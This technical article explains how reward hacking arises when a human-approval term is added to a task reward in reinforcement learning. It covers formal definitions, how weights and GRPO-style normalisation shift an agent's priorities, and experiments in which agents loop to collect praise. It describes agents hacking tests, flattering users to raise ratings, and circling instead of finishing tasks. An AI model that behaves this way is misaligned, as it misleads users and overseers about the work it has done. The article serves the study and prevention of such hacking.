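# Reward hacking of a human-feedback term in an agent's combined reward: mechanisms, detection and prevention

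## What a combined reward is and what counts as hacking it

In reinforcement learning, a combined reward is a training signal that adds a score for doing a task to a score for people's approval. Researchers have trained robots and simulated agents on combined rewards since the 2000s, and companies now use them to train chatbots and coding assistants. The approval score is open to reward hacking, in which an agent finds behaviour that raises the score but does not serve, or undermines, the purpose its designers intended.

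### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, define the agent's policy as the probability of selecting each action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

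G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that many training methods treat each prompt separately, so each response gets one reward and there are no later rewards to discount. A coding agent that edits files and runs commands over dozens of turns is closer to the standard reinforcement learning setup, in which an agent takes a series of actions.

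### The sum

The combined reward is

R = R_task + λH

Suppose a coding assistant has to fix a bug. The task reward, R_task, is 1 if the project's tests pass after the fix and 0 if they fail. The human-feedback term, H, represents the user's opinion of the work. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes a coding tool that prompts users for a rating out of five stars at the end of each segment of work. If these ratings are scaled linearly so that one star counts as 0 and five stars as 1, four stars give H = 0.75. The feedback weight λ determines how much the rating counts relative to the tests. With λ = 0.2, a fix that passes the tests and earns four stars receives 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.15, while a fix that fails the tests but earns five stars receives 0.2.

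The formula has several notations. Najar and Chetouani write R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the trainer's raw signal. They also describe Knox and Stone's version, R + β·Ĥ, where Ĥ is a learned prediction of the trainer's signals and β is a weight that decays over time.

Production systems combine more terms. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose reward in the last training stage was the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a language term. The reasoning term came from fixed rules applied to mathematics, code and logic problems, and the general term came from models of human preference applied to all other requests, so the two did not usually score the same answer. All the terms still train the same network, so a change that one term rewards can spoil behaviour that another was meant to protect. OpenAI's *Expanding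 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that the company withdrew for excessive flattery, says that ChatGPT's training also combines signals for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer.

### Why designers add approval to a task score

Task rewards are often sparse. Every failed bug fix scores 0, whether the agent got one line wrong or misread the whole problem. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-RM* that tests cannot rank two successful fixes against each other either. Human reactions can add intermediate rewards, which speed up learning.

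Task rewards also miss some of what people want. Alibaba's Qwen Team builds training tasks for coding agents from real changes to public software projects. Its paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that what a maintainer wanted may depend on offline discussions and project conventions that neither the instruction nor the tests record. Some tests in the team's data even required typographical errors in the output. For other work, such as writing, DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to build a dependable automatic score. People can still say whether they like the result, which is usually easier than writing a scoring rule or producing an ideal answer themselves.

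### Forms of human feedback

The earliest form of human feedback was live praise and scolding, in which a trainer watches the agent and responds as it acts, by button, speech or gesture, or in a few experiments through electrodes that record brain activity. TAMER, a framework from 2009, assumes that the trainer has an internal rule that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to each action in each state. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that agents in a later version of TAMER were not limited by their trainers' own skill at the task. TAMER+RL, an extension, combines the human signal with the environment's reward, so it is an early example of a combined reward in the sense used here.

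Chatbot developers more often pay annotators to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Comparisons are cheap, but they don't show how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which evaluators always recognise that one kind of response is worth 1. They recognise that another kind is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value and score it 0 in the rest. The second kind still averages 4 despite these mistakes, yet it loses most comparisons with the first.

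Ordinary users supply a third kind of signal through thumbs, stars and emoji, or by continuing the conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on heart reactions. They argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share real users' priorities. The Qwen Team goes further and calls users the most faithful verifiers, since the intent is theirs. Users' judgement does seem to be what matters, but a click seems a less faithful record of it. About 0.1% of messages in Meta's data received a heart, often as a conversation was ending on friendly terms, and Han and colleagues warn that using hearts alone would over-weight positive tone.

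None of these sources can provide feedback fast enough for a training run that produces millions of responses. Designers therefore train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would score a behaviour, and use its predictions in place of human scores. Meta's version estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart. H is then a prediction of approval, and the reward model's mistakes become part of the reward.

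### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields a winner, whereas the sum needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting the network to make the choices annotators made as probable as possible.

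Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. Fitting the network to this comparison raises that answer's score relative to the other's. But the comparison doesn't show whether the annotator was rewarding the name or the careful tone, and the network can only learn that from other examples, if at all.

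The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. The constant is harmless when an agent gives one response per prompt. But if the agent receives H at every step of a long task, a positive constant rewards it for taking more steps.

### Proxy reward, true reward and hacking

The proxy reward is what the agent trains on, and the true reward is what the designers want. In the coding example, the proxy is all of R, including the tests. The true reward might be how well the code serves the user over the following months, which no one can measure during training. The task reward is also only a proxy, and an agent can hack it. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the Qwen Team's agent "resolved" tasks by hacking the tests at a rate of 28.57% before the team added a quality judge and behaviour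 monitoring, and 0.56% afterwards.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) informally describes reward hacking as a clever "easy" solution that maximises the written objective but perverts its intent. One of its examples is an office-cleaning robot whose success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

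*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. Suppose a household values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though cleaning the kitchen is still unrewarded. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe in a small setting, but the paper proves that hardly any pair of rewards is safe once every randomised policy is allowed.

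A reward is hackable if a bad step exists, even if training never takes it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines hacking relative to a starting point, the base policy. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters, and hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes while cars drive as people usually do, but the correlation breaks down when an algorithm optimises speed. The definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal and results that are merely mediocre.

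That threshold is awkward for a sum of terms, because a real gain in one term can hide the exploitation of the other. Suppose training teaches the coding assistant to fix more bugs and also to end every report with flattery that raises its ratings. The true reward is higher than at the start, so this isn't hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The flattery is a hack in the wider and more common usage, because it raises the proxy without increasing the true reward. The wider usage therefore suits combined rewards better.

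These definitions all describe much the same mechanism. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between an output's true and proxy rewards the proxy gap, and describes hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well at the expense of the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) traces the gap to requirements that the evaluation omits and requirements that it tries to assess but gets wrong. With user feedback, the first happens when a user never looks for security holes, and the second when a user mistakes a confident summary for a thorough fix.

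Either error may be rare at first. Suppose one response in a hundred contains a trick that the evaluator scores above everything else. Few users will see it, but if training repeatedly draws a hundred responses and reinforces the one with the highest score, it will reinforce the trick about 63% of the time.

Over-optimisation is continued training on a proxy past the point where the true reward stops rising and begins to fall. In the typical course that Skalse and colleagues sketch, both rewards rise at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. To limit this risk, DeepSeek's researchers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with that signal may lead to reward hacking.

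### Trade-offs and noise

An agent that gives up some task reward for more approval is not necessarily hacking the combined reward. DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping its written reasoning in one language, and kept this term even though tests showed that it slightly reduced performance, because people find the result easier to read. This was a trade-off the designers knowingly accepted. It would have been hacking if the model had padded its reasoning with empty sentences in the right language. If the weight λ overstates how much performance the designers would give up for approval, the agent can also raise the combined reward while the true reward falls, even when the tests and the ratings are each perfectly accurate.

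Hacking requires feedback errors that depend on what the agent does, such as a habit of rating longer answers higher. Random errors slow learning but give the agent nothing to exploit, because they are no more likely for one behaviour than for another. However, a reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy judgements can turn random errors into fixed ones, which a policy can then find. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from inattention, but some reflects differences in what people want, and a single score tends to favour the majority.

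### Distance from a trusted policy

Designers discourage the trained policy from moving far from a trusted earlier policy, called the reference policy. For a language model, this is typically the version trained to imitate good example answers but not yet trained on the reward.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs sampled from the trained policy, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to an output. It equals zero when the policies are identical.

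### Routes of exploitation

If λ or the scale of the human-feedback term H is set so that approval earns more reward than the task, the agent can pursue approval at the task's expense. It can also keep repeating actions that earn praise and never finish the task. When a reward model replaces human judges, the agent can exploit the model's errors, and when the feedback comes from users, it can exploit quirks in their reactions. It can also influence or mislead the people who judge it.

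## How weights and scales decide which term the agent serves

### The feedback weight as an exchange rate

Each extra unit of the human-feedback term H adds λ, the feedback weight, to the combined reward. Training therefore favours giving up task reward whenever λ times the gain in H is larger than the task reward lost.

Suppose an assistant can answer a request in three ways:

| Response | Task reward | H | Combined reward |
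|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.2λ |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.8λ |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5λ |

B gives up 0.3 of task reward for 0.6 of approval, so it beats A only when λ exceeds 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Designers might well want that trade. C fails the task completely, but it beats A once λ exceeds 1/4.8, or about 0.21, and it beats B once λ exceeds about 0.17. B therefore never has the highest combined reward, because C already beats both A and B by the time λ is high enough for B to beat A.

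C can do this because approval has no upper limit in the example, which makes even a small weight unsafe. A useless response beats A whenever its H exceeds 0.2 + 1/λ, which is just over 100 at λ = 0.01. If H were capped at 1, C would beat A only if λ were above 1.25, and B would be the best response for any λ between 0.5 and 3.5.

Unlike star ratings, the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model have no upper limit. A five-point lead gives a response a 99.3% predicted chance of winning a comparison, and a ten-point lead gives it a 99.995% chance. The policy can therefore earn five more points of H, the human-feedback term, from a change that hardly affects which response people would choose.

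The exchange rate also depends on the units of H. With λ = 0.2, the gap between a one-star and a five-star rating changes the combined reward by 0.2 if the designers rescale ratings to run from 0 to 1, and by 0.8 if they use raw stars. Switching to a reward model with more widely spread scores has the same effect as raising λ.

### How normalisation cancels the weight

Many training methods don't use the combined reward directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. It gives each response i an advantage:

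A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here std is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

Now suppose that every response in the group fails the task, or that every response passes, so that R_task has the same value c throughout. Then:

R_i = c + λH_i

R_i − mean(R) = λ(H_i − mean(H)), and std(R) = λ · std(H)

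A_i = λ(H_i − mean(H)) / (λ · std(H)) = (H_i − mean(H)) / std(H)

Both the task reward and λ cancel out of the advantages. Four failed bug fixes rated two, two, four and four stars have H values of 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, and their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1 whether λ is 0.2 or 0.001. A group of two broken fixes and two working ones, all rated the same, would have the same four advantages. Training therefore reinforces broken code that pleased its user in the first group as strongly as it reinforces working code in the second.

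The size of the rating gap doesn't affect the advantages either. If the four ratings had differed by a hundredth of a star, the advantages would still have been −1 and +1, so a reward model's smallest errors can cause full-sized updates.

In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) includes ε in its version of the derivation and shows that the weight approximately cancels as long as λ · std(H) is much larger than ε, which the paper sets to 0.000001. In the bug-fix example, λ would have to fall to about 0.000004 before ε halved the advantages.

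Gwak and Ritter saw this effect in their own training. They gave a small model +1 for agreeing with the majority answer to a maths problem and −1 for disagreeing, plus a bonus based on how its confidence varied during the response. The bonus never exceeded 0.05, so a disagreeing response could not score higher than an agreeing one. But when every response in a group gave the same answer, the bonus alone determined the update. This was not necessarily harmful, since one version of the bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about two percentage points. With human feedback, the effect is more worrying when all the responses are wrong, because the update then rewards the wrong response that people like best.

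Uniform groups are common when a task is very easy or very hard for the agent. If each response has an independent 50% chance of passing, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are uniform. At a pass rate of 90% the share is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. As the agent masters a task, approval therefore determines more of its training on that task.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested very small weights on a term for response length rather than human feedback. They trained a small model on maths problems with a bonus for short correct answers, and in some runs added a length term for wrong answers. With a weight of 0.01 on that term, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8% and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 901. The researchers attributed much of this to groups in which every answer is wrong.

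The evidence for that explanation is mixed. One of their two runs without the term also collapsed, to 59.6%. Their formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, whereas their explanation assumes the opposite. The experiment shows that this kind of training is fragile, but it doesn't establish that the tiny weight caused the collapse.

### Groups with both passes and failures

When some responses pass and others fail, λ no longer cancels. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that both terms share the same denominator, so their relative weights within the group stay as the designers set them. But a term's influence also depends on how much it varies. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard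 deviation of the total reward.

The relative influence of the two terms therefore depends on how λ · std(H) compares with std(R_task). Suppose λ is 0.2 and the standard deviation of H is 0.25, so the weighted feedback term has a standard deviation of 0.05. If 8 of 16 responses pass, the standard deviation of the task reward is 0.5, and the feedback term has a tenth of its influence. If 15 of 16 pass, the task reward's standard deviation falls to 0.24, and the feedback term has about a fifth of its influence. If all 16 pass, the task reward is the same for every response, so only the feedback term distinguishes them.

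The more variable reward dominated when Ichihara and colleagues asked models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added a score for accuracy to a score for readability, and readability varied more. One model, a small version of Meta's Llama, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It returned a simplified English sentence, which earned 0.99 for readability.

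Across the test set, that model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate language-model judge rated its translations above the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. The other two models in the English-to-Japanese test also lost accuracy, but the judge rated their translations above those of their untrained versions.

A high-scoring failure can make training discourage a correct response. At λ = 0.3, responses A, B and C have combined rewards of 1.06, 0.94 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.17. If they form a group, A has a negative advantage even though it completes the task, because the failed response C raises the mean above A's reward. *GDEPO* (2026) proves in general that other reward terms can give a correct response a negative advantage.

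### Normalising each reward separately

One remedy is to standardise each reward within the group before adding them up. Ichihara and colleagues did this in 2025, and with the Llama model the judge's preference for the trained version rose to 68.8%. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO, computes

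A_i = (R_task,i − mean(R_task)) / std(R_task) + λ(H_i − mean(H)) / std(H)

and then normalises these totals across the whole training batch. A reward that doesn't vary within a group contributes zero. In an all-failing group the first part vanishes, but λ still multiplies the second. Approval therefore has less pull there than the task has in other groups, unless every group in the batch is uniform.

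However, the weight is now an exchange rate between standard deviations instead of units of reward. In a group of just A and B, each response is one standard deviation above the mean on one reward and one below it on the other. GDPO therefore prefers B only when λ exceeds 1, although the original exchange rate was 0.5. The threshold for preferring C to A in a group of two is also 1, however high C's approval is. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows algebraically that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its standardised values. Standardising offers some protection against runaway scores, but the designers lose the exchange rate they chose.

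Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. When a small Qwen model learned to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. In one coding test with rewards for passing tests, staying short and avoiding crashes, programs passed 65.6% of test cases with either method, but 2.5% had bugs with GDPO, compared with 3.9% with GRPO.

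The team also tried subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This restores λ in uniform groups, but the tool-calling model never learned the required format and scored 0% on it.

Even with separate normalisation, lowering a weight did not reliably change the agent's priorities. When Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of over-long answers hardly changed. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right, so the model learned to do that first. Pleasing a user may similarly be easier than fixing a bug. A designer can train at several weights and compare the results, as Meta's researchers did with heart reactions, but the NVIDIA results suggest that the agent's behaviour may hardly change over a range of λ and then change suddenly.

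Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this change, a larger DeepSeek model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME instead of 53.1%, although the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. If designers gave H only for successful responses, a group of responses that all failed would produce no update, but a group that all passed would still train the agent on approval alone.

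Other researchers have had less success with GDPO. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with rewards for accuracy and length. GDPO met the length limit 97.8% of the time, but average accuracy was 13.4%, compared with 39.0% for the plain weighted sum and 25.8% before training. Accuracy may have fallen because standardising inflates a reward that nearly every response already earns. If 15 of 16 responses meet the length limit, the one that misses it lies almost four standard deviations below the mean, however little the designers care about that limit. On tool use, GDPO beat the plain sum. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, GDPO and GRPO were almost level for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 percentage points ahead for the largest.

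Both teams were testing GDPO against methods of their own. DVAO keeps the plain sum in the numerator and divides it by the weighted total of the separate standard deviations. CorrGRPO also keeps the sum, but its denominator depends only on the correlations between the rewards. Applying each formula to a group in which every response fails, and ignoring ε, gives:

| Method | Advantage in an all-failing group | Does λ still matter? |
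|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (H_i − mean(H)) / std(H) | No |
| GRPO without division | λ(H_i − mean(H)) | Yes |
| GDPO, before the batch step | λ(H_i − mean(H)) / std(H) | Yes |
| DVAO | (H_i − mean(H)) / std(H) | No |
| CorrGRPO | λ(H_i − mean(H)) | Yes |

DVAO had the best overall results in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but it shares GRPO's blind spot. Their length and format rewards came from fixed rules, so the tests provide little evidence of how the method behaves with a reward model that has exploitable errors. Separate normalisation has a clearer advantage when the weights themselves must be meaningful, as in constrained training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adopts it because a shared denominator would make the weights interfere with one another.

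### Why almost any added term makes a reward hackable

Even if training follows the stated λ exactly, the combined reward can rank some policies differently from the true reward. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that this is almost unavoidable.

A reward is trivial on a set of policies if they all earn the same expected return from it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the set in the same order. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent.

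The set of all randomised policies that depend only on the current state meets this condition. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, that two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant, but this omits the case of equivalent rewards. Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best.

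The reason is that expected return is linear. For each state and action, let F be the expected number of times that a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is each reward multiplied by its visit count, added up:

J = r · F

Here r lists the rewards and F lists the visit counts. Now take two rewards, r₁ and r₂, ignore any part of them that no policy can affect, and scale both to length one. If θ is the angle between them, a small step in the direction r₁ − r₂ changes the two returns in proportion to

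r₁ · (r₁ − r₂) = 1 − cos θ and r₂ · (r₁ − r₂) = cos θ − 1

The first return rises and the second falls unless θ is zero, in which case the rewards are equivalent. There is always room for this step because the set is open.

Adding a feedback term changes the reward's direction. If the tests in the coding example captured everything the designers wanted, adding λH with any positive λ would create at least one reversal, except in special cases such as approval that only repeats the tests' ranking. If the designers also value approval for its own sake, then to avoid reversals they would have to set λ to exactly the rate at which they value it. A smaller error in λ reduces the angle between the combined reward and what the designers want, but it doesn't remove the reversals.

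This result depends on randomised policies. Suppose only the task matters and λ is 0.1. Responses A, B and C then have combined rewards of 1.02, 0.78 and 0.5, the same order as their task rewards, so there is no reversal if the agent must always give the same response. But a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has an expected combined reward of 0.812 and an expected task reward of 0.6, compared with 0.78 and 0.7 for always giving B. Switching from B to the mixture raises the proxy (the combined reward) and lowers the true reward (the task reward), so the pair is hackable.

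A hackable reward may do no harm. In the same example, if training at λ = 0.1 finds the policy with the highest combined reward, the agent always gives A, which is also the best response for the task. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will take a bad step or estimate the damage.

Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict. It counts reversals of any size, as well as valuable behaviour that the proxy overlooks. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue one. Still, the theorem shows that a small λ alone can't guarantee safety. How likely hacking is in practice depends on which policies training can reach and how hard it optimises, and experiments are needed to find out.

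### Feedback terms that reinforce themselves

A feedback term can also grow while the system is in use, even if λ stays fixed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) describes objectives with a component that reinforces itself until it outweighs what the designers meant to measure. In its example, an algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, so the advertisement looks more popular and gets still larger type. A brief burst of popularity can therefore make an advertisement permanently dominant. The designers wanted clicks to show which advertisements were useful, but clicks increasingly reflect the size of the type.

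A combined reward can contain the same loop if the agent's behaviour affects the ratings that later train its reward model. Suppose each round of retraining widens the approval gap between A and B by 30%. A feedback weight λ fixed at 0.1 then has the effect of a weight of 0.48 after six rounds and 0.63 after seven, with no large jump in any single round. The seventh round takes it past the point where B beats A.

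Normalisation would hold the spread of H steady, but it would not stop the feedback loop, because the most prominent advertisement would still collect the most clicks and stay at the top. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a fixed reward function in advance, separately from the agent's interaction with the world. The agent's behaviour then can't change the reward function, but new feedback can't improve it either, which they warn may create other vulnerabilities.

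## Why agents repeat whatever people praise

Even with a fixed reward function and a modest feedback weight, approval can outweigh the task if the agent can collect the same approval many times. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic example, which used a programmed reward rather than human feedback. A simulated agent was trained to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal.

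*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small numerical example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1 and returns the bicycle to the same place. Without discounting, each additional trip increases the total reward, so the agent never finishes.

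This is a positive cycle, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state with net positive feedback. Subtracting 3 for each backward move would remove the net gain, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping. A designer can program that penalty, but human trainers would have to apply it themselves.

### Teaching a dog to walk in circles

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people create positive cycles when they teach. Participants had to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by staying on a path. The dogs moved on a grid of nine tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the upper right corner, and the other four tiles were garden.

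In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 single moves, which covered every possible move on the grid and were each made by a different dog. After each move, they chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild but uncomfortable shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. This route follows the path to the last tile before the house, cuts back through the garden and ends where it began. The average total was +1.20 (standard error 0.20), and 36 of the 39 participants gave a positive total. A dog that maximised its rewards would do better to keep circling than to go inside. But no dog in this experiment walked the whole loop, and people might have responded differently if one had.

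In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The researchers had scripted its moves, but participants rated its responsiveness 3.45 out of 5 on average. The dog improved over the first five days, walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and took the loop on the eighth. The average total reward for the loop was smaller, at +0.67 (standard error 0.19), and 24 of the 37 participants gave a positive total. Rewards for correct steps had declined since the third day but were still positive. Ho and colleagues suggest that some teachers were weaning the dog off rewards. The dog took the loop only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would eventually have corrected it.

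In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) calculated the behaviour that would maximise each person's feedback in the first experiment. At a discount factor of 0.99, 38 of the 39 sets of responses led to some kind of loop. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different labels on the scale, loops were about as common with only physical responses, such as a biscuit or a rub (36 of 40 people), as with only scolding and praise (35 of 40). In later experiments people trained live learning algorithms, some of which did maximise reward. Across all the experiments, the researchers report a strong bias towards using feedback as communication.

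### Praise as a reward and praise as a comment

Ho and colleagues contrast two ways a learner could interpret a treat. A reward-maximising learner values the treat itself and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so it may accept two scoldings now for four treats later. An action-feedback learner takes the treat to mean that its last action was correct in that situation. It doesn't add up feedback from different steps, so a loop of actions has no special value to it.

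The 2019 paper expresses the second kind of learning as Bayesian inference:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Here π* is a policy the teacher might have in mind, and fᵢ is the feedback on action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The learner gives more weight to policies that would make the feedback it received more likely. Suppose it starts with a 50% belief that "up" is correct, and expects teachers to praise 90% of correct moves and 10% of incorrect ones. One instance of praise raises its belief to 90%, and a second to almost 99%. By the tenth lap, more praise barely changes its belief, whereas a reward maximiser gains as much from the tenth instance of praise as from the first, apart from discounting.

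Most participants seem to have had something like the second learner in mind. In the 2015 analysis, 17 of the 39 rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. This creates an even easier loop, because the dog can earn rewards by walking back and forth without entering the garden. Only one person gave feedback that suited a reward maximiser. Participants generally recognised the appeal of future treats, though, since 92% thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

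The two learners also respond differently when praise stops. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give the example of a toddler who keeps trying to open a box after her mother has encouraged her and left. A learner that values only the encouragement would have no reason to continue. Weaning an agent off praise therefore reduces the reward it gets from repeating a loop, but it can also make the agent stop doing what it was taught. With a combined reward, the task reward may keep that behaviour going.

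### What a loop is worth

Suppose an agent is one step from finishing a task that pays a single reward of 10 and then ends. It could instead walk a loop that earns +1.20 of human feedback over six steps, or 0.2 per step on average. Ignoring any praise for finishing, the value of looping forever is

0.2λ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.2λ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, looping forever returns 20λ, so it beats finishing the task for a reward of 10 when λ is above 0.5. The same threshold applies to a single extra lap, which earns about 1.17λ but delays the task reward by six steps, reducing its present value from 10 to about 9.41. The trade-off is the same after every lap, so if one extra lap is worth the delay, the agent does best to keep looping.

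| Discount factor γ | Value of looping forever | Looping beats finishing when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2λ | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.67λ | 15 |
| 0.9 | 2λ | 5 |
| 0.99 | 20λ | 0.5 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 |

The second experiment's lower total of +0.67 gives a threshold of about 0.9 at γ = 0.99. The threshold rises in proportion to the task reward, but at γ = 1 no finite reward for finishing is large enough.

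At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next step, so the average of 0.2 per step is just a rough guide. In the dog task, the loop goes from the tile beside the house into the garden, a step that a trainer would normally punish. An agent with γ = 0 would then finish the task at any λ.

### Positive circuits

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) call this the positive circuits problem and link it to a bias towards positive feedback. They examined data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game gave mostly positive reward.

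*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found a similar bias when 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving well. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have stopped punishing it because it didn't seem to react.

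Knox and Stone tested how this bias affects far-sighted agents by training agents with different discount factors on 19 reward models fitted to the car trainers' feedback. The car failed to reach the goal within 400 steps, the worst possible performance, with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 at γ = 0.99. Every model still predicted more human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the proxy reward rose even though the agents stopped doing the task. But the trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given far-sighted agents different feedback.

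A second experiment removed that mismatch. Forty-two people each trained a simulated robot frog to find water in a 30-cell maze, and each frog's agent used one of five discount factors. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference in full success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was highly significant, even though each group had only seven to ten people. Of the 42 reward models, 35 (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit.

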